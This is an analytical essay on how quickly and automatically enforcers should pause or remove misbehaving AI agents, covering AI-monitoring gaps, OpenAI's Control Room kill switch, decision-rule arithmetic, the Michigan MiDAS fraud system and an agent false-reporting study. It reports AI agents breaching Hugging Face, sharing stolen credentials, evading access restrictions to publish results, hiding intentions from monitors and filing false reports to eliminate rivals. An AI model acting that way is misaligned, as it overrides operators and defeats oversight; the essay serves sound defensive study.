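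Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident. If a company discovers such a refusal only during an attack, finding a replacement adds to its response time.

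OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the attack almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Neither company had needed to know this to contain the damage. Hugging Face cut off the attacker's access without knowing who it was, and OpenAI began stopping its runs a day before it made the connection. Estimates of the time needed to act should therefore include time to identify the attacker when the action is a sanction, but usually not when it is a pause.

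### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In June, OpenAI's test continued while staff were unsure whether to stop it. The company has since changed its procedure. Its monitors check the reasoning a model writes out as it works and the actions it takes, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If the teams it pages cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

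OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.

Whether a one-hour response is fast enough depends on which event triggers the alert. An alert when the agents reached the public internet, just after midnight on 8 July, would have come more than three days before the first leak from Hugging Face. After that leak, the agents took only 26 minutes to share working Hugging Face credentials with one another, so a one-hour response to the leak would have been too late to stop them. An enforcer with slow procedures therefore needs alerts for early, less harmful violations, and has to accept more false alarms.

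### Watching whole sequences of actions

For some violations it is hard to say when the time to act should start counting, because no single action breaks a rule. On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different case. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and had released it to a limited number of its own staff. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one task only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its access and posted the results on a public website.

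OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, and the company concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It built a monitor that checks the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alert was false. Because containment is automatic and review comes afterward, the time a person takes to decide no longer uses up the time available to act. However, the reviewer is also the person who wants the task finished, and may be too ready to let the model continue.

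OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, but OpenAI published no catch rate. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It said the first version of the monitor interrupted people more than necessary and was being adjusted.

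That account gives no computing cost, but OpenAI gave a figure for its wider monitoring programme in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The programme covers training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all inference with Astra, a more capable model that was unreleased at the time. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing this represents. If it monitored half of its inference, and all inference cost the same, the total inference bill would rise by about 10%.

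Developers that don't pay for monitoring may face longer stoppages. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its research systems, and it reports that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Compared with that, 20% for monitoring looks affordable for a large developer, though it might not be for a small company.

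Spending money on monitoring does not guarantee detection, either. The Next Web cites earlier OpenAI research, which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning does not catch everything and can lead the model to hide its intentions. If a monitor misses a violation, it goes undetected until someone else notices it.

### Activity outside the monitor's reach

The same is true of activity that no monitor reads. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on the coding work its staff did with AI than on research runs, and the Hugging Face break-in came from research runs. An estimate attributed to METR is that between 75% and 94% of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Eligible traffic is not necessarily monitored, so the share that a monitor read could be lower.

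Even a small gap in monitoring can account for most of the average detection time. Suppose that violations are spread evenly over all the traffic, that the monitor finds those it can see in two minutes, and that people take six hours to find the rest. The average detection time is about 23 minutes with 94% coverage and about 92 minutes with 75% coverage. Making the monitor instant would cut each average by less than two minutes. The averages also understate the danger of any single violation in the gap, which runs for the full six hours. If agents are more likely to break rules where the monitor can't see them, the averages will be higher than these.

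### Control Room and its 35 seconds

In September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI found a way to contact an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

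OpenAI announced a remedy called Control Room on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, someone marks its number as terminated, and the software then refuses all further requests from it, whether or not the job cooperates. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers write and change their own job code all the time, while nearly all model output passes through a few central systems.

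A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor is an AI model that follows the model in training and can order a stop when it finds a problem. This would prevent a repeat of September's confusion, since nobody would have to wonder whether a stop had happened or should happen. It would also let software make the decision, at least until a person reviews it.

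After Control Room receives an order, it takes at most 35 seconds before the job can get no more output. This delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. The library would lose 17 or 18 pictures in 35 seconds.

The 35-second figure covers only the shortest part of the response. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that it leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. On 19 July, Control Room could have cut off the known runs within 35 seconds of an order at 17:37, but it would not have made the order come earlier, at 12:03. The figure is also OpenAI's own claim. CIOL adds that the company has published no independent test results, and no data on how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

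When Control Room is unavailable, the software also refuses all requests until the service returns. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The design prevents an attacker from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary fault could halt a lot of harmless work. Control Room covers only research, where OpenAI can accept such interruptions more easily than it could in a service that customers depend on. The company has separate ways of taking down its public models.

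Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. CIOL notes that the job's own program may keep running after it loses access to the model. For example, a script that the model has already written and started could go on deleting files. After the July break-in, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 internal file stores that agents had used to exchange messages, then begin rebuilding the affected systems. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials.

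Some effects cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted publicly, but others working on the same problem had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cite the withdrawn post.

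## Deciding which actions a machine may take alone

If the library waits for its duty librarian, it permanently loses 228 photographs. That is a reason to let software hold the agent without asking, but the software will also sometimes hold an agent that is doing its job properly. The choice depends on how often that happens and how much harm each mistake does.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. An organisation shouldn't need the same rule for every enforcement action. It may make sense to pause an agent automatically but require a person's approval before deleting it.

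### The decision rule

When a monitor flags a system, three quantities matter:

- p is the precision, the share of flagged systems that really broke a rule.
- D is the extra harm a rule-breaking system does while the enforcer waits for a person.
- C is the cost of acting against a system that broke no rule.

Acting at once saves D when the flag is right and costs C when it is wrong. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, waiting avoids C altogether, so the enforcer should act automatically when

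p × D > (1 − p) × C.

Rearranging this shows that the precision, p, must exceed C / (C + D). If a mistaken action does as much harm as the delay, more than half of the flags must be right. If it does nine times as much harm, more than 90% must be right.

D covers only the harm that faster action prevents. Payments that the furniture maker's agent completed before the alert don't count, since that money is gone either way. A flag on the wrong agent counts as false even if another agent did break a rule. This is a serious mistake because the enforcer stops useful work while the real violation continues.

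### A million sessions a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day and 100 of them break a rule. Its detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. That gives 95 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8.7% of the flags are correct. This happens even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one session, because legitimate sessions outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one.

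Each real violation causes $10,000 of extra harm while the company waits for a person. A mistaken pause costs $50, and a mistaken deletion costs $20,000.

| Per flag | Automatic pause | Automatic deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm prevented on average, p × D | $868 | $868 |
| Cost of mistakes on average, (1 − p) × C | $46 | About $18,300 |
| Lowest acceptable precision | 0.5% | 66.7% |

Over a day, automatic pauses and automatic deletions would each prevent $950,000 of harm. Mistaken pauses would cost about $50,000, while mistaken deletions would do about $20 million of damage to legitimate customers.

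More than nine in ten of the pauses would still be mistaken, which the company may find hard to explain. If customers leave because of the interruptions, C should include that loss and would be higher than $50. Pausing remains worthwhile until a mistaken pause costs about $950.

The answer also depends on how common violations are. If only one session a day broke the rule, the same detector would save about $9.50 per flag and cost $50 in mistakes, so even the pause would be a bad choice. Better detection helps, but at the original rate of violations, automatic deletion would be worthwhile only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one legitimate session in 21,000, compared with one in 1,000 now.

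A 95% catch rate is optimistic by current standards. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight consistently. If the company's detector caught half of the violations, a pause would still save about $476 per flag and cost about $48. But 50 violations a day would go unflagged, and the decision rule would not apply to them.

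Detectors that weren't designed for AI agents can flag them falsely. Sophos, a security company, examined its own records from Windows computers and found that agents' work was triggering its blocking rules. Agents write code, install software and try one approach after another when something fails, and some of this looks like an attacker's activity to the detector. A company that measures its false-positive rate on human users will therefore probably underestimate the rate for agents. These mistakes also tend to happen at the same time. One software update might make every agent in the company look suspicious, and pausing all of them would cost far more than $50 each.

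*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) shows how wrongful blocking affects useful work. Embodied agents act through a physical or simulated body, and a guardrail is software that checks an agent's actions and blocks unsafe ones. The agents completed 64.77% of safe tasks without a guardrail, 63.76% with one that had a false-positive rate of 3.36%, and 11.33% with the most aggressive guardrail.

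### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers make two kinds of mistake. Let m be the chance that the reviewer clears a system that did break a rule, and H the total extra harm when that happens and nobody stops the system. Let a be the chance that the reviewer approves action against a system that broke no rule. For an action that nobody reviews afterwards, the rule becomes

p × [(1 − m) × D + m × H] > (1 − p) × (1 − a) × C.

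Both kinds of mistake strengthen the case for automation. Missed violations raise the left side, provided H is larger than D, because if the decision waits for a person, nobody may ever act. Wrongful approvals lower the right side, because waiting no longer protects every innocent system. Suppose the company's reviewer clears 20% of real violations, each of which then does $50,000 of harm, and approves 30% of the deletions that should not happen. The left side rises from $868 to about $1,560, and the right side falls from about $18,300 to $12,800. The right side is still much larger, so automatic deletion is still a bad idea.

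Suppose the reviewer approves 93% of deletions regardless of the evidence. The two sides are then about $1,110 and $1,280. They are close only because this reviewer would delete almost as many innocent sessions as the software would. A designer who gets this result should replace the review process or stop deleting sessions, because automating the deletions would save only the reviewer's salary and leave nearly all of the damage.

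The 93% comes from a real but different setting. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, cites Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone does not show how many mistakes users make. It does suggest that designers should measure a reviewer's accuracy rather than assume it.

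Reviewer mistakes matter much less when software pauses a system first and the same person reviews the pause later. A reviewer who would have refused a justified pause will probably lift it, and the harm will resume, but the pause will have prevented D by then. The original rule therefore remains roughly right.

### Hold first, decide later

Once a system has been successfully paused, waiting to delete it does almost no further harm. Suppose the pause reduces the harm of waiting from $10,000 to $100, the cost of storing and guarding the paused session. Even if 99% of flags are correct, automatic deletion would then save an average of $99 per flag but cost an average of $200 in mistakes, so the decision to delete should still be left to a person.

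An enforcer should therefore split the decision in two, letting software apply a reversible hold and leaving anything lasting to a person. In the hypothetical company, this arrangement keeps nearly all the benefit of speed and avoids the $20 million in wrongful deletions.

Under this split, the company would need about 23 reviewers working eight-hour shifts if each of the 1,095 daily flags took ten minutes to review. With fewer reviewers, the holds would last longer and cost more than $50, which is one reason to limit their length. The split fails if the hold does not stop the harm, so the hold must cover the agent's accounts and tools as well as its access to the model.

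### Sorting the ladder of actions

Many organisations don't have the numbers the rule needs, but they can roughly estimate C from three properties of an action: whether the enforcer can undo it, how many people and systems it affects, and how much harm a mistake does before someone corrects it. The defaults below assume an ordinary business system.

| Action | Can the enforcer undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Default |
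| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | Yes, with a correction | One operator | A few minutes' attention | Automatic |
| Redirect | Yes, at the next step | One task | A second attempt | Automatic |
| Rate-limit | Yes, but not the lost time | One agent | Slower work | Automatic |
| Pause | Usually, if its work and records survive | One agent and those who rely on it | Hours of lost work | Automatic if narrow, with later review |
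| Revoke credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones | Every agent that shares the login | Lost work and repairs | Automatic for one agent's own login |
| Shut down | Partly | Everyone who uses the system | Interrupted services | A person |
| Delete | No, without a backup | Users and investigators | Lost work and evidence | A person |
| Penalise the owner | Partly | A person or firm | Money and reputation | A person |

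The same type of action can affect very different amounts of work. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Software might safely halt a single request by itself, but a person should decide whether to halt an account because that could stop hundreds of unrelated jobs.

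A few irreversible actions do so little harm that a machine can take them alone. If a company permanently cancels one agent's stolen password, it can't safely restore the old one, but staff can issue a new one in minutes. But a pause that is easy to lift may still cause serious harm while it lasts.

Commercial products differ on whether a person must trigger a shutdown. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, CrowdStrike requires an authorised administrator to do so, while a product from Trust3 AI can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Buyers of a product that acts automatically should ask how often agents below the threshold have broken a rule. An agent that tidies test data will need a different threshold from one that answers customers.

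### Redirecting an agent instead of blocking it

Redirecting an agent lowers C, because an agent given a safe alternative can often finish its task. In the Check Point experiments, software compared each planned action with the agent's original assignment, then allowed it, blocked it or suggested another route. According to ETN, an outright stop can leave behind, for example, a half-finished software migration or an unanswered customer request.

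Those results come from a vendor, and other vendors stand to gain from the same conclusion. Airlock Digital, which sells a similar feature, claims in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) that simply blocking an action can make an agent's behaviour riskier.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), at Columbia University and the University at Buffalo, ran a more informative comparison in *Environment Steering*, using simulated tasks in which text that the agent reads contains planted instructions. In one task, a user wants to buy the same shirt again, and an advertisement in an email tells the agent to buy diet pills too. The software records where each piece of information came from and blocks the purchase if the product number came from the email and not from the user's order history.

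The researchers then changed only what happened after a block. In all three versions, attacks succeeded about 0% of the time.

| After the first violation | Change in task success, compared with no defence |
| --- | --- |
| The run ends | −36.2% |
| The agent gets a general refusal and may try again | −10.5% |
| The agent learns which rule it broke and which records it may use | +6.5% |

The message made the agents more useful without making them less safe, because the software checked every new attempt as strictly as the first. Airlock's warning about plain blocking doesn't fit this experiment well, since agents that received a general refusal did no more damage than the others.

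The results also cast some doubt on Check Point's advice to stop hijacked agents at once and redirect only over-eager ones. The agents in this experiment had encountered hostile instructions, yet specific feedback brought many of them back to their tasks. This is encouraging for cases where the software can check every action that matters. Relying on feedback would be rash when an attacker still controls the agent, because the attacker could use it to learn where the limits are.

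The three-way comparison used only one model, and the benchmarks mostly test single actions. An AI model wrote most of the rules the software enforced, and some were too strict. In a separate test, they made a model called Kimi K2.5 complete fewer tasks. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies gave the laboratory money or computing time, although none was selling this system.

Redirecting an agent also takes time. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which trains a guardrail to send feedback to agents, notes that the agent is slowed down because it must write a new plan after each correction. A few extra seconds might matter to a company that trades shares, though they would not matter to the furniture maker.

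### Published rules for grading autonomy

Some engineers already set limits on what software may do according to the consequences of a mistake. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. An agent may read information anywhere. It may also propose changes anywhere, because a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. It may make changes alone in development and in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), but must notify staff when it does so in staging. Changes in production, the live system, need approval. Deletion needs approval in development and staging, and the system refuses it outright in production.

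These tiers limit agents doing ordinary work, so applying them to an enforcer is an analogy. Taken literally, they would make enforcement software wait for approval before pausing another agent in production, even if each minute of waiting cost thousands of dollars. The tiers account for the harm a mistake could do but not the harm from delay, which matters more in enforcement than in routine maintenance.

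Podala Narasimha partly fills this gap with circuit breakers. These halt an agent and call in a person when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same thing, when the system has repeatedly refused its requests, or when a change has not improved the problem that prompted it. He considers runaway repair loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker. The design is one independent researcher's proposal and includes no measurements.

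In IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, recommends automating "according to consequence". Software could isolate a single laptop within seconds when the evidence is clear, but actions that are harder to reverse or reach further would need approval, and some would be off-limits. He adds that early detection achieves little if the response has to wait for someone to click a button.

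Slankamenac proposes that leaders choose which processes can tolerate immediate action and accept that "maybe one or two percent" of those actions will be mistakes. That figure is one practitioner's rough estimate, and it would require a precision of at least 98%. The invented company could reach that only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 500,000 legitimate sessions, and to do so it would have to give up automatic pauses that do far more good than harm.

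A fixed tolerance can also be too generous. With 98% precision, the rule allows an automatic action as long as a mistake costs less than 49 times as much as the delay. If a mistaken pause costs a business $50 and a mistaken shutdown of its ordering system costs $100,000, two mistakes in every hundred actions would cost $100 for pauses and $200,000 for shutdowns. Leaders need to set a different tolerance for each action or approve a maximum expected loss.

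### Harm that is both fast and irreversible

Suppose an AI agent at a clinic starts publishing patient records on a public website. Later review cannot undo the harm once strangers have read the records, and every second of delay adds to it, which is a strong argument for automatic action. But the enforcement software may react only after the worst record has gone out, and if it responds by permanently destroying data, nobody can correct a mistake.

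The clinic can avoid much of this conflict by delaying publication, just as the furniture maker's bank could delay payments to unlisted suppliers. Its software could hold each new public post until a person approves it, replacing the harmful action with a delay that can be reversed. Podala Narasimha's design suspends requests for risky changes in this way and shows a reviewer who made the request, why, and exactly what it would do. Approval covers only that request and expires, so an agent can't use it for something else.

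If an attacker's agent finds a route that avoids the approval step, the software should take the narrowest reversible action that works, such as blocking the connection carrying the records out.

Sometimes the only effective response is irreversible. Suppose that wiping a server by mistake would destroy $400,000 of work, and waiting for a person would let a harmful agent do another $1 million of damage. If these estimates are sound and more than about 29% of such flags are right, the decision rule is to let software wipe the server, because waiting would lose more money on average.

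The estimate of p is the weak point. IT-Online notes that attackers will plant text in emails, logs and web pages to push a defensive AI system towards a particular action. An attacker who learned about the automatic wipe could try to trigger it, and precision measured on ordinary days would then be useless as an estimate of p. A tested backup solves the problem by making the wipe reversible. Without one, a person should make the decision, and the organisation should accept that the decision will sometimes come too late.

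### Pauses that are themselves dangerous

In a hospital, a power grid or a payment system, a pause may do as much harm as the violation. A mistake would then cost far more than $50. If a mistaken pause cost $200,000 and waiting during a real violation cost $10,000, more than 95% of flags would have to be right for automatic pausing to be worthwhile.

If an agent that adjusts the dose on hospital drug pumps starts giving overdoses, patients may die before a nurse can read an alert, so there is reason to stop it automatically. But patients may also depend on the drugs, so a pump that stops because of a false alarm can kill as well. The hospital needs a safer action than either carrying on or stopping. Software might return each pump to the last dose a clinician approved, block further changes and call a nurse. This is only a short-term measure, because a patient's condition can change.

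Simply freezing an AI agent is harder to justify on a power grid. Operators must keep supply and demand in balance, so fixed settings can become dangerous within minutes. Automatic containment makes sense only if conventional control equipment or trained staff can take over immediately. Otherwise, it is better to block only the command that breaks a rule and leave the agent running.

A payment system can hold suspicious transfers in a queue, so pausing only those transfers is fairly safe. Stopping every transfer is riskier, because people may be unable to buy food or medicine. Software could hold individual payments on its own, while a person decides whether to halt the network.

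In each case, the people who run the service have to choose and test the fallback before an incident. Slankamenac makes a similar point about businesses, whose leaders must identify the processes that must keep running. A security team cannot tell from the agent's logs alone that a patient depends on the agent.

### Rare catastrophes

The decision rule is least useful for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a developer's monitor checks for signs that a model is helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands. With no confirmed past cases, nobody can say what share of the monitor's flags are correct, and any figure for the harm is a guess.

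Whether a machine should pause an AI system on its own depends on estimates of how often its flags are right and how much waiting would cost when they are. If a mistaken pause costs $50 and one flag in a thousand is right, pausing is worthwhile when waiting on a correct flag would cost more than about $50,000. If one flag in a million is right, that threshold rises to about $50 million. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about either estimate.

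Supporters of automatic action can argue that a machine should pause an AI system even on weak evidence, because a brief pause does limited harm while a catastrophe may do more harm than anyone can calculate. But the same reasoning would justify a pause on almost any suspicion, and then harsher actions for a little more protection. Staff who saw hundreds of false alarms would be tempted to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

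A developer can estimate the cost of automatic pauses by running the monitor on ordinary traffic and counting the flags. If the monitor raises three flags a year and each triggers a pause that costs $100,000, the protection costs $300,000 a year, even if every flag is false. The developer can then decide whether that is worth paying, as it would with insurance, without knowing the probability of a disaster. If the monitor raises three flags an hour, the developer needs a cheaper action, such as holding a single answer while someone reads it.

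This supports an automatic hold whose drawbacks the developer has accepted, but not automatic deletion or automatic action against other people's systems. Those would have much greater drawbacks, and the hold gives a person time to consider them. The lack of an alarm also doesn't prove that there is no danger. Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks every time, so a developer facing a possible catastrophe should also restrict what the model can do before any alarm.

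## The case for and against capping an automated enforcer's powers

Even an enforcer that only pauses agents can do serious damage if one fault makes it pause them all, or if a competitor learns how to get agents paused. A cap offers some protection against both by setting fixed limits on whom an automated enforcer may act against, how severely, how often and for how long. An organisation can then work out the most it could lose even if every decision the software makes is wrong. But the cap also limits the software when it is right, which is why some writers want an enforcer that nobody can resist.

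### One faulty rule, thousands of cases

If enforcement software applies a rule incorrectly, it gets every case wrong until someone corrects it, while an official's misreading affects only the cases that official handles.

Michigan's unemployment agency had this problem with MiDAS, a system it switched on in October 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The targets were people and the software was primitive, but it could detect, decide and punish without anyone's help. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the steps:

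1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit payments and flagged apparent overlaps.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days by post.
3. A set of if-then rules decided the case. A missed deadline counted as deliberate fraud. So did certain answers, including "I needed the money", even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose.
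4. It demanded the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount and interest of 1% a month.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then some of their wages.

Errors at one step carried over to the next. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and properly claim benefits for the other eight. If the employer did not report wages by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks at $500 a week, which made the eight honest claims look false. The questionnaire might then go to an old address, because the system reviewed claims going back six years and the agency did not check that addresses were current. MiDAS treated the lack of a reply as proof of intent, although the system could not assess intent.

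Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. A wider review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of these and was refunding $20.8 million.

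Keeping staff involved did not solve the problem. People who sued over MiDAS at first claimed that almost nobody had reviewed its decisions, but they later dropped the claim, and the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have been fully automatic. Staff who decided cases themselves had to apply the same if-then rules. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said that, among cases with some staff involvement, it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year. That is better than 93%, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

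A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* quotes the advice. Under that advice, an examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval. Examiners who agreed would apparently need none, so agreeing would have been easier.

A cap on the number of findings might have worked better than either arrangement. MiDAS flagged about 2,400 cases a month on average. If it had been allowed only 1,000 before someone outside the process checked a sample of 50, it would have stopped within two weeks at that rate. With an error rate of 93%, about 46 of the 50 would have been wrong.

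Instead, the system ran for 22 months. Metro Times reports that it produced a backlog of 23,000 appeals, so its errors also overwhelmed the people meant to correct them. According to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. About 3,000 people eventually shared a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

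An enforcer can also do harm when its rule is correct. In August 2003, a worm (a self-copying program) called Blaster was spreading between Windows computers. Someone released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia entered vulnerable computers, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic slowed or blocked networks, including some that did not need its help. Its author had limited how long it could act by setting it to delete itself at the start of 2004, but there was no effective limit on how fast it spread or whose computers it entered. The expiry date was four months away, too late to help networks that failed in the first week.

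### False reports against competitors

MiDAS and Welchia did their damage without anyone trying to misuse them. An enforcer that acts on reports also has to cope with people and agents that lie, because getting a competitor removed can be worth money. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents would exploit such an enforcer. They built three simulated environments:

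- Marketing agents wrote social media posts about their products and competed for votes from 64 simulated users.
- Chatbots answered the same request in pairs, and simulated users voted for the better answer.
- Fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse if they caught too much.

The researchers adapted each environment's rules from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Half the agents were good and half were bad, and each simulation lasted 15 rounds. The researchers made some bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish. They made others by giving them instructions, which ranged from winning at all costs to explicitly misusing the reporting system. Any agent could report another. In the simplest version, every report removed its target for the rest of the simulation, and nobody checked whether the report was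 true.

Among the marketing agents and chatbots, this enforcer removed good agents nearly as fast as it removed the bad agents produced by training. Nobody had trained or told those agents to file false reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic, because a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, while a fishing agent gains more from removing one that takes too many fish. Agents ordered to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishing environment too, and those reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

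The researchers then tried several remedies while keeping removal as the penalty. Having a small AI model check each report before anyone acted on it improved the results in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty. Removing agents that filed false reports worked very well against those with explicit orders to misuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker had wrongly rejected.

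A reliability score avoids treating one mistake like a habit. The score depends on how many of an agent's reports have proved valid (v) and how many false (f):

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the enforcer checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a bad record needs to file several reports or have other agents' support. If the check confirms a violation, the enforcer removes the target.

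An agent could still keep a fairly good score by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version therefore penalizes each false report more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, for example, the first false report adds 3 to the score's denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

| Agent's record | Plain score | Score with escalating penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
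| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 9 valid, 1 false | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The agent with ten valid and ten false reports could trigger a check with two more reports under the plain score, but would need ten more under the escalating one. The honest agent with one mistake keeps its influence under both scores.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each enforcer on how well it removed bad agents without removing good ones. An enforcer that removed agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The table gives the scores for bad agents that came from training.

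| Enforcer's rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the target of any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Plain reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

No rule performed best in all 12 combinations, but the one with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of them. Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots. In the main result, the best enforcer removed good agents at half the rate of the simplest one while catching the same share of bad agents. In effect, the score caps how much enforcement an unreliable reporter can set off.

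The simulations were much simpler than a real platform. Agents were either good or bad, and their populations were fixed. On a real platform, the owner of a discredited agent might open a new account and start again with a score of 2/3, so the score's reliability depends on how well the platform knows who owns each agent. The study did not test attacks on the AI model that checks reports. Another AI model decided which agents had really broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the reports it counted as false may have been accurate.

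The study also did not test shorter penalties, an obvious cap on the enforcer's powers. Removal was the only penalty, so a false report in the first round kept a marketing agent out of the other 14. If the enforcer could only pause an agent for one round, a lying competitor would gain much less from each false report, although it could keep filing them.

### Rules written for people who use judgement

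Software also enforces rules that were written for people to apply with some leniency. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues showed the effect by giving programmers speed data from a car and asking each to write software that enforced the speed limit. For the same journey, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or many, which speed limit laws don't make clear. The question had never come up when officers did the work, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading. A sensor in a car takes readings continuously. At one reading a second, ten minutes above the limit could mean one ticket or 600.

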